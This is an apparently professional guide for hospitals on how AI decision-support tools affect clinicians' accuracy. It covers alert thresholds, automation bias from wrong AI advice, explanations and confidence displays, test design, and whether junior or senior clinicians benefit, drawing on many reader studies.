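For someone running a service, the right comparison depends on the options available. If a clinician must make the decision, the case for buying the AI depends on how the team compares with the clinician alone, including the cost of the clinician's time. If the AI could lawfully handle some cases alone, comparing the team with the AI matters too, because patients in those cases would be worse off with a team that scores lower than the AI. Even when a clinician must decide, it is worth measuring how the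 AI performs alone, because if it scores much higher than the team, clinicians are getting good advice and not using it. In the kidney trial, the gap between the AI and the team was almost 20 percentage points, about as large as the benefit of giving clinicians the AI.

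## What the AI shows clinicians, and how its errors mislead them

Buyers or developers make choices that partly determine how well the final decision reflects the AI's ability, such as how high a score must be before the system raises an alert and what appears on the screen beside its answer. These choices affect how often clinicians accept good corrections (d) and how often they keep their right answers when the AI gives bad advice (s).

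### The alert threshold

Many detection tools calculate a score for each patient and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the sick patients (higher sensitivity) but also sets off more alerts for healthy ones (lower specificity). A hospital can't work out from those two figures alone what share of its alerts will be true, because the answer also depends on prevalence, p, the share of patients who have the condition:

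share of alerts that are true = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

The table applies this to a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Prevalence | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 | Missed patients per 1,000 | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |

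If nine in ten of an AI tool's alerts are true in a reader study where half the patients are ill, the same tool would produce eleven false alarms for every true alert on a screening list with 1% prevalence. If a nurse needs three minutes to check each alert, checking the false alarms would take about five hours per 1,000 patients. Strong and colleagues found reports that frequent false alarms and poorly integrated interfaces added to the work of review and disrupted clinicians' tasks.

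The effect on attention is harder to quantify. At 1% prevalence, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 92% of the time. Using the tool can therefore teach nurses to ignore its alerts, and those who do will miss the nine sick patients it flagged.

Whether raising the threshold helps depends partly on how common the condition is. Suppose a higher setting gives 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. On the screening list, it cuts false alarms from 99 to 20 but misses two sick patients instead of one. The change is worthwhile if missing one more patient does less harm than 79 false alarms. On a ward where half the patients are ill, the same change misses 50 more patients to avoid 40 false alarms, which is justified for hardly any serious condition. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds and put the hospital's own prevalence into the formula.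 The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can shift if the hospital's patients have milder or more advanced disease than the vendor's test patients had.

### Missed findings and false alarms

A false alarm gives the clinician something to check, such as a mark on a scan or a named diagnosis, and misleads when the clinician finds a reason to agree with it. When the AI misses a finding, the clinician has nothing to check and may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is well and stop looking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided.

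An AI's false positives and false negatives can both mislead clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the study of an AI that withholds some predictions, clinicians decided whether to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. When the AI was wrong about a condition, seeing its prediction raised unnecessary treatment from 40% to 55% and missed treatment from 31% to 41%. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners changed to a wrong decision in 16.4% of cases after wrong AI guidance, and false positives and false negatives misled them equally.

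Replacing the bad predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician brought unnecessary treatment back down to 41%, but missed treatment stayed at 42%. Clinicians seem to have read the message as a weak "no", even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition. Undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. The experiment also made the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a working system wouldn't have those. Developers who add a "no opinion" output should test whether clinicians treat it as reassurance.

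### How much a wrong prediction costs

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, measured in one experiment how much good AI predictions improved performance and how much bad ones worsened it. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases in a remote-monitoring scenario. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations marking the relevant data, and with both. In every condition they saw the patient's vital signs and lab results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

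*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients, so a loss can exceed 100%. If a nurse without AI rated emergencies 7 and other patients 4, a 60% improvement would widen the gap from 3 points to 4.8, while a 120% loss would turn it into −0.6, meaning the nurse was slightly more concerned about the patients who were safe.

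Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect to that of predictions. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". The AI misled participants on some cases that nurses handled easily without it.

If each prediction either improved performance by about 60% or worsened it by about 108%, the average effect would stay positive until more than a third of predictions were the harmful kind. Hospitals would be very unlikely to buy a tool that misled nurses that often, so a trial that reported only the average would make this one look successful. The size of the loss is less certain for practicing nurses because nearly all the participants were students, and with only ten cases, the extreme results must rest on very few patients.

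An earlier study of practicing clinicians had similar results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without image explanations. Each diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with a standard model and some with one the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The standard model without explanations raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, a model that behaved like the biased one in a fifth of cases would cancel almost all of its benefit in the rest.

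### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and physicians often choose when to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

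If the flawed advice hurt physicians' performance only on the three altered cases, the drop averaged about 28 points per case. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

Clinicians who agree with a wrong AI answer might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by running the AI in the background even when physicians could not see it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time if it was hidden and 55.8% of the time if they could see it. Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to the AI, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One of the study's authors works for the tool's maker.

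Even when clinicians rarely change their answers after seeing an AI's advice, those changes can add more errors than they correct. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They changed their answer after seeing the AI's estimate in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

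Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were even more stubborn. They kept 85.6% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted its correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong themselves. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem for them than automation bias. By the formula in the previous section, they could not have achieved complementarity however good the AI was, because s and d add up to just under 1.

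### Do explanations expose errors?

Explanations are meant to let clinicians check the reasons for an AI's answer as well as the answer itself. If a heatmap for pneumonia highlights a shoulder bone, or a cited guideline is about another drug, the clinician has a reason to reject the output. This works only if the mistake is visible in the explanation and the clinician looks for it.

An AI's explanation can mislead clinicians because it is also an argument, and people can find an argument convincing even when its conclusion is false. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

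Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in a setting where they had a good chance of helping. Their biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and the explanation images highlighted these features, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without. The difference of 2.3 points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may have prevented a good part of the loss or made it worse.

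Many language-model tools now offer citations as a form of explanation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with the answer and sources of a system called CORA. For each source, physicians recorded whether it supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their behavior differed sharply depending on how they judged the sources. The table compares their rates with those of the dermatologists described above, who used a different tool.

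| Group of decisions | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (s) | Accepted a right answer when wrong themselves (d) | s + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, all decisions | 64.6% | 64.3% | 1.29 |
| CORA, at least one source judged supportive | 34.8% | 76.9% | 1.12 |
| CORA, no source judged supportive | 92.0% | 34.0% | 1.26 |
| Dermatologists with another tool | 85.6% | 10.0% | 0.96 |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians became more willing to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. This was reasonable on average, because sources seemed supportive more often when CORA was right. Physicians judged a source supportive in 121 of the 171 decisions (71%) where they were wrong and CORA was right, and in 23 of the 48 (48%) where they were right and CORA was wrong. That difference is why s + d is higher for all decisions together than for either group alone. But in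 the 23 decisions where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer 15 times.

Those 23 decisions are a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the apparent support at random. A wrong answer with a plausible source may also be tempting without it. The study shows that apparent support and deference are correlated, but measuring how much of the deference the citations cause would require an experiment that varied them.

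The format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were randomized to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 over the bare diagnosis. The ranked list did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no AI. When the list's top answer and its justification were both wrong, 80% of radiologists' diagnoses matched that answer, compared with about 30% for the other two formats.

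The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages the search for a sixth possibility. They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their figures give little support to this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with the bare answer (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct). They did accept correct diagnoses more often with the reasoning. The model was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% instead of 75%), but a regression that allowed for its correctness still favored this format. The format may well be useful for getting good advice accepted. The rates for wrong answers also come from different cases, since the ranked list was wrong on seven and the step-by-step output on four.

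Other results are similarly modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Strong and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of explanations or uncertainty displays. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported extra mental load or over-reliance, so at least seven reported both.

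Some of the favorable studies could not have detected the harm. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so any feature that made the advice more persuasive would have looked beneficial. Since the 106 pooled experiments showed no significant average gain from explanations, a buyer should ask the vendor for evidence that explanations increase acceptance of correct advice more than of incorrect advice.

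### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help clinicians find the outputs most likely to be wrong. At a minimum it should be calibrated, so that outputs labeled 90% are right about 90% of the time. It should also be lower for outputs that are more likely to be wrong. A tool that is right in 88% of cases and labels every output 88% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show the clinician which outputs to check.

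Showing a confidence score can also do harm, since clinicians may be less careful when confidence is high. Suppose that without a score, clinicians who start with the right answer keep it 60% of the time when the tool gives wrong advice. With a score, they keep it 90% of the time when the score flags the wrong advice as doubtful, but only 40% of the time when it does not. If the score flags half of the tool's errors, the overall rate rises to 65%. If it flags a quarter, the rate falls to 52.5%. In this example, showing the score helps overall only if it flags more than 40% of the errors.

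There is some reason to think a good score could help. In the Barrett's esophagus study, examiners who wrongly followed the AI tended to be unsure, and the AI's assessment was often unstable in the same cases. Showing them that instability would have warned them when they most needed it, though the researchers did not test this.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to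 13.9).

This is the best experimental support for such displays among the studies described here. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from other families, not on ChatGPT's own confidence, so physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. Other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a natural one, which they might make too. A hospital considering a similar display should check how many of its tool's real mistakes the other models flag.

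### Testing a tool on the cases it gets wrong

According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods say that tests of AI for safety-critical settings must at least evaluate people and AI together and cover the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. A hospital can run these tests on past cases, so that no patient is at risk.

1. **Find the failures.** Run the tool alone on local cases with known diagnoses. Separate its missed findings from its false alarms, and mark the errors that would do serious harm.

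2. **Calculate how many readings the test needs.** Estimating s to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 decisions in which the clinician would be right and the AI is wrong. With the 80% clinician and 88% AI of the earlier example and independent errors, only 9.6% of ordinary cases are of this kind, so an unselected sample would need over 900 readings. If the hospital selects cases that the AI gets wrong, about 110 are enough, for example 11 clinicians reading 10 such cases each. Because answers from the same clinician or on the same case resemble one another, the true requirement is somewhat higher.

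3. **Mix in correct outputs.** Clinicians who meet an error in every second case may grow suspicious, and the test will then overstate their vigilance in daily work. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the first ten mammograms carried only correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

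4. **Get an unaided baseline.** Have comparable clinicians read the same cases without the tool, and count how often they make the same mistake as the AI. Only errors beyond that number are due to the tool.

5. **Test the screen that staff will use.** If the vendor offers explanations or confidence scores, randomize who sees them. Ask separate experts whether each explanation is medically correct, because *AI Consilium* recommends evaluating correctness apart from persuasiveness.

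6. **Report s and d separately.** Give s for missed findings, for false alarms and for the severe errors, with the number of decisions behind each figure.

7. **Convert the result to real frequencies.** If the AI is wrong in 12% of ordinary cases, clinicians alone would get 80% of those right, and s is 0.65, the tool will cause about 3.4 wrong decisions per 100 patients. With the same clinicians and AI and a d of 0.6, it will also prevent about 10.6. Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on which patients are among the 3.4, so the hospital should set its limit for severe errors before it sees the results.

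8. **Repeat the test after a fix.** AI Frontiers warns that a patch can introduce new weaknesses and that no test finds every failure. The repeat should therefore include new failure cases as well as the repaired ones, and check whether clinicians notice when the tool is wrong and recover.

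## Which clinicians benefit, and how that depends on the AI's reliability

The common advice to give AI tools to junior clinicians might hold only when the tool is reliable. The reason for the advice is that juniors make more mistakes for the tool to correct, but they may also be worse at noticing the tool's own mistakes.

### Evidence that juniors gain most

Reader studies often find that AI helps junior clinicians more than senior ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. With AI, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among juniors and 4.4 among seniors, and every pathologist improved. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed studies of broken bones on X-rays and found the largest gains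 among trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists, though it did not pool the results.

How much clinicians benefit from AI may depend more on whether they are working outside their specialty than on their seniority. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested a language-model system on acute stroke treatment decisions. With the system's support, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists, while expert specialists showed no significant gain. Seniority made little clear difference among non-specialists. The odds of a correct decision rose about fourfold for juniors (odds ratio 3.96) and threefold for seniors (3.22), with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

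Some studies cited for the common advice don't compare how much junior and senior clinicians gain from AI. In *Bridging the experience gap*, junior anesthesiologists scored 61.7 for accuracy without AI and 86.0 with a language model, close to the 91.7 that seniors scored without it. The result is useful to hospitals short of senior staff, but the comparison didn't include seniors using AI, who might also have improved.

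*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of lung nodules (small spots that may be early cancer) on CT scans. AI raised juniors' sensitivity by 17.4 percentage points across three studies and seniors' by 11 points in one study. Singh and colleagues warn that this doesn't show juniors benefit more, because the studies defined the groups differently. A reader with five years' experience counted as junior in one study and senior in another. The junior estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 31.6 points, which includes the senior figure.

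*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) applied the same experience bands to every study that reported individual readers' results. The last column of the table is calculated from its sensitivity figures.

| Experience | Sensitivity without / with AI | Specificity without / with AI | Fall in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
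| Under 5 years | 62% / 77% | 88% / 91% | 39% |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% / 77% | 79% / 89% | 38% |
| 10 years or more | 77% / 85% | 88% / 93% | 35% |

Sensitivity rose by almost twice as many percentage points for readers with under five years' experience as for those with ten or more. But the AI reduced missed cancers by a similar proportion in every group, and the most experienced readers gained less mainly because they had missed fewer cancers to begin with. For a hospital with a limited number of licenses, the percentage-point gain is more useful because it reflects how many extra cancers are found. The proportional reduction is more useful for judging whether experienced readers make good use of the AI, and in this case they seem to.

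These figures are rough because different studies contributed to each band, and many studies had only one reader in a band. The junior readers also gained the least specificity, so a hospital worried about false alarms would rank the bands differently.

Reviews that count studies give less support to the common advice. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) covers 38 studies of chest imaging and cites six in which less experienced physicians benefited more and two in which more experienced physicians did. In one of the latter, an AI for lung nodules significantly helped board-certified radiologists but not residents. A tool helps clinicians only if it corrects the kind of mistake they make. The study's researchers suggested that this AI mainly prevented missed nodules, while the residents' errors were more often false alarms.

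In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Some of the nine may have been too small to detect a difference, but there is little reason in these results to assume that experts and non-experts will benefit differently in any particular setting.

### Experience among 140 radiologists

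In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested the common advice on 140 radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patient cases for 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. One group of 107 read 30 cases without AI and 30 different cases with it, while the other 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without AI.

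For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The error was the distance between that number and a reference probability, and the AI's effect was the error without AI minus the error with it. If the reference is 10 and a radiologist answers 30 alone and 25 with AI, the error falls from 20 to 15, so the effect is +5.

The effect of AI varied between radiologists, from −1.3 to +1.4 points, while their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14. To see how well a perfect predictor of benefit could do, Yu and colleagues split the radiologists by their actual gains, corrected for measurement noise. The half with larger gains improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

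They then tried to predict those differences from years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. None of the three characteristics predicted the differences alone either. The results were the same when the researchers measured how well the radiologists' probabilities separated patients with a finding from those without it.

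The study compared radiologists with other radiologists, so it doesn't contradict the large gains among non-specialists in stroke care. It is strong evidence against choosing radiologists for an AI tool by their years of experience. But the AI gave only probabilities, and a tool that marks or explains the finding might help less experienced readers more.

### Why poor performers can seem to gain more

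Years of experience are only a rough measure of skill, so Yu and colleagues also tested whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI gained more from it. This test is vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad or good scores to be followed by scores closer to the average.

Suppose that 100 radiologists are equally skilled, with a true average error of 10 points, and that AI has no effect. On any set of cases, luck is equally likely to raise a radiologist's measured error to 12 or lower it to 8. Without AI, about 50 radiologists have an error of 12. When they read again with AI, luck is again as likely to help as to hurt, so their error averages 10 and they appear to have improved by 2 points. The other 50 or so, who had an error of 8, also average 10 the second time and appear to have worsened by 2. These results would wrongly suggest that AI helps weaker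 radiologists and harms stronger ones.

Split sampling avoids this by using one set of cases to measure skill and another to measure the AI's effect. In the example, the radiologists who were unlucky on the first set are no more likely than the others to be unlucky on the second.

| Error without AI, first set | Error without AI, second set | Error with AI | Apparent gain from first set | Gain from second set |
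|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 on average | 10 on average | +2 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 on average | 10 on average | −2 | 0 |

When Yu and colleagues used all cases to measure both clinicians' error without AI and their gain from using it, each extra point of error went with an apparent gain of 0.357 points (p < 0.001). When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the link was no longer statistically significant. Three individual findings showed a link at first, but none did after a correction for testing 15 findings. Splitting the cases makes the measure of skill noisier, which makes any real relationship look weaker, so they also adjusted for that.

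The problem remains when a study groups clinicians by their scores without AI on the same test, but not when it groups them by years of experience or job title, which luck on the test doesn't affect. A hospital should therefore ask how any study of "weak" and "strong" performers measured skill, including the primary care simulation mentioned earlier, in which physicians with lower unassisted accuracy gained most.

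A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small link between radiologists' skill and how much they gain from AI, and a later analysis found one. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) studied 227 radiologists from the same project and measured their skill on cases other than the one being scored. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more. The link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) at first, but became significant when the analysis also accounted for how well radiologists judged their own accuracy, which is discussed below.

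### The AI's errors as a moderator

The AI's accuracy on a case did predict whether it helped. Yu and colleagues grouped its predictions by their distance from the reference probability.

| Error in the AI's prediction | Effect on radiologists (positive is better) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.679 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.509 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.556 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.569 |
| Over 80 | −16.845 |

The worst predictions were rare, with only 371 assessments in the bottom row compared with 176,130 in the top row. Multiplying each effect by its count shows that errors over 80 points offset only about 5% of the benefit from accurate predictions. Yet the overall effect was close to zero, so the more common errors of 20 to 80 points must have done much more harm in total. A hospital that investigates only its tool's largest errors will miss most of this harm.

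Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were equally far off but too low, and all those in the bottom row appear to have been too high. Radiologists improved, on average, when the AI's number was 20 to 60 points too low. This could happen if their own estimates were often too high and the low number pulled them toward the reference. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from the pattern, because the AI's number, the radiologist's estimate and the true probability are all related.

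The pattern did not hold for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where the AI had worse effects when its predictions were more accurate. There was also no clear trend in how well radiologists separated patients with a finding from those without it.

A manager knows a clinician's experience in advance. The manager can't know how wrong the AI will be about a future patient, but can know how often it has been wrong about each finding and type of patient. If a tool is reliable for fluid around the lung but poor for rib fractures, the hospital can display only its output on fluid. That would probably do more good than showing every output to junior clinicians and none to senior ones.

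### The same AI with a junior and an expert

The formula for team accuracy introduced earlier shows how reliability and expertise combine. Suppose that all clinicians keep 60% of their right answers when the AI is wrong (s = 0.6) and accept 70% of its right answers when they are wrong themselves (d = 0.7). If their errors are independent of the AI's, the clinician's accuracy alone (H) and the AI's (A) give a joint accuracy of

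T = H × A + 0.6 × H × (1 − A) + 0.7 × (1 − H) × A.

A clinician with 65% accuracy and an AI with 88% accuracy are both right in 57.2% of cases. Only the clinician is right in another 7.8% of cases, and the clinician keeps the right answer in 4.7 of those 7.8 percentage points. Only the AI is right in 30.8% of cases, and the clinician adopts its answer in 21.6 of those 30.8 points. Together they are right in 83.4% of cases.

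| AI alone | Clinician alone | Together | Change for the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 65% | 83.4% | +18.4 points |
| 88% | 90% | 91.8% | +1.8 points |
| 75% | 65% | 76.9% | +11.9 points |
| 75% | 90% | 86.3% | −3.7 points |

The less accurate clinician gains more from either AI, which fits the common advice. The expert gains a little from the better AI but does worse with the weaker one than alone. A tool that is 88% accurate in one hospital and 75% in another, perhaps because the scanners or patients differ, would help all the clinicians in the first hospital but make the experts in the second less accurate.

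The clinician breaks even when the right answers gained from the AI equal those given up because of it. In terms of odds, this happens when

A / (1 − A) = [(1 − s) / d] × H / (1 − H).

With the same s and d, a clinician who is 65% accurate gains from any AI that is more than about 51% accurate. That threshold rises to 70% for a clinician who is 80% accurate, 84% for one at 90%, and 92% for one at 95%. A department can put its own figures into the formula before deciding whether its best readers should see the AI's output.

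The assumption that s and d are the same for juniors and experts is probably wrong. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which tested an AI for eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of their preliminary decisions when the AI's top prediction disagreed with them, and experts changed 42.6%. Clinicians who defer to the AI more often accept more good corrections but also give up more right answers. Huang and colleagues found that individual physicians using the same agent corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing its advice. Those shares include cases that the agent also got wrong, so d itself would be higher.

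Changing s and d can reverse the result for the expert. If the expert keeps 90% of right answers (s = 0.9) and accepts 40% of good corrections (d = 0.4), accuracy with the 75% AI is 90.8% instead of 86.3%, so the weaker tool does no harm. If the junior yields more (s = 0.3, d = 0.8), accuracy with the 88% AI is 84.2%, slightly better than before. With the 75% AI, the junior reaches 74.6%, which is still far above 65% but now just below the AI alone.

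### Experiments that varied expertise and correctness

To find out how s and d differ in practice, researchers need to give both correct and incorrect advice to clinicians at several levels of expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. After the ten correct suggestions described earlier, it was wrong on 12 of the remaining 40. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either matched or contradicted expert opinion. The table shows how often participants chose the right category for the mammogram in the 2023 study and the right next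 step in the patient's care in the 2026 study.

| Participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammography, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast reports, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Breast reports, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the mammography study, the gap between the most and least experienced readers was 2.6 points when the AI's suggestion was right and 25.7 points when it was wrong. If readers behaved the same way at other error rates, experience would matter more with a less reliable AI. The overall gap would be about 4 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time and about 10 points with one that is right 70% of the time.

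Wrong suggestions still often misled even the most experienced radiologists, and moderately experienced ones did little better than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that no working AI made the suggestions, so the study measured how radiologists responded to what they believed was an AI. The 30% error rate was also high, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is rarely wrong.

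In the breast-report study, the AI's errors misled early-stage residents much more than advanced residents. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 92% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right, but in 48% when it gave a low risk for a cancer. Advanced residents stayed at about 90% regardless of the AI's estimate. But the advanced residents had all completed a training rotation in breast imaging, so the difference could reflect seniority, practice on this task, or both. Residents also read written descriptions instead of images, so they didn't have to spot the lesion themselves.

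*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice that was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Both groups did far worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy.

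When the advice was inaccurate, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time. Each physician received only two inaccurate pieces of advice, so these figures don't reliably show how many physicians are prone to following bad advice. On average, radiologists were wrong in about half of these cases. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of error each time, 25% would have been wrong twice and 25% right twice. The actual figures were 28% for each, so luck accounts for most of the apparent difference between individuals. That may be why none of the personal characteristics in the study, including years of experience, predicted who followed bad advice.

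None of these three experiments measured the same decisions without AI advice, so they can't show which clinicians benefit from it. They show only how much more accurate clinicians are when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Juniors in particular might have made some of the same mistakes without the advice.

The aneurysm study described earlier did include unaided readings. When the AI wrongly marked healthy stretches of artery, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of them as certainly normal, compared with 63% without the marks. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The very experienced readers rated 63% as certainly normal both with and without the marks. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually cautious person could account for much of the result.

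*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) compared clinicians' judgments before and after they had help from an AI that analyzes sound. When the AI was right, 17.5% of assessments changed from wrong to right and 2.8% from right to wrong. When the AI was wrong, 1.9% changed from wrong to right and 10.6% from right to wrong. Across all 800 assessments, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, even though the AI was wrong in a third of them.

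After first disagreeing with the AI, postgraduate trainees switched to its answer in 67.4% of cases and chief physicians in 9.2%. But the evidence for a difference by experience disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences in how individual readers responded to the AI. A few compliant trainees and a few stubborn chiefs can produce a large gap between ranks even if rank is not the cause. A later section covers how many participants such a comparison needs.

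Some experiments, like the strep throat study described earlier, include only correct advice and so can't show this trade-off. In one such experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that marks on the image raised accuracy by 5.7% among non-radiologists (p = 0.04) and by 3.4% among radiologists (p = 0.12). The result supports giving non-specialists marked images only if a hospital already knows the marks are nearly always right.

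### Experience, task skill and skill at judging AI

"Expert" can mean three things, which a hospital can measure separately. Experience is a clinician's years of practice or rank. Task skill is how often the clinician is right without AI on the cases in question. Skill at judging AI is the ability to tell its good advice from its bad, measured by how far s + d exceeds 1.

Task skill strongly predicts how well a clinician will perform with AI, even if it is a poor predictor of how much the clinician will gain. In the study of 140 radiologists, those with the smallest errors without AI had an average error of about 8 points with it, while those with the largest errors without AI had about 15. A hospital that wants the most accurate result for a dangerous case should therefore still assign it to its best reader, with or without AI.

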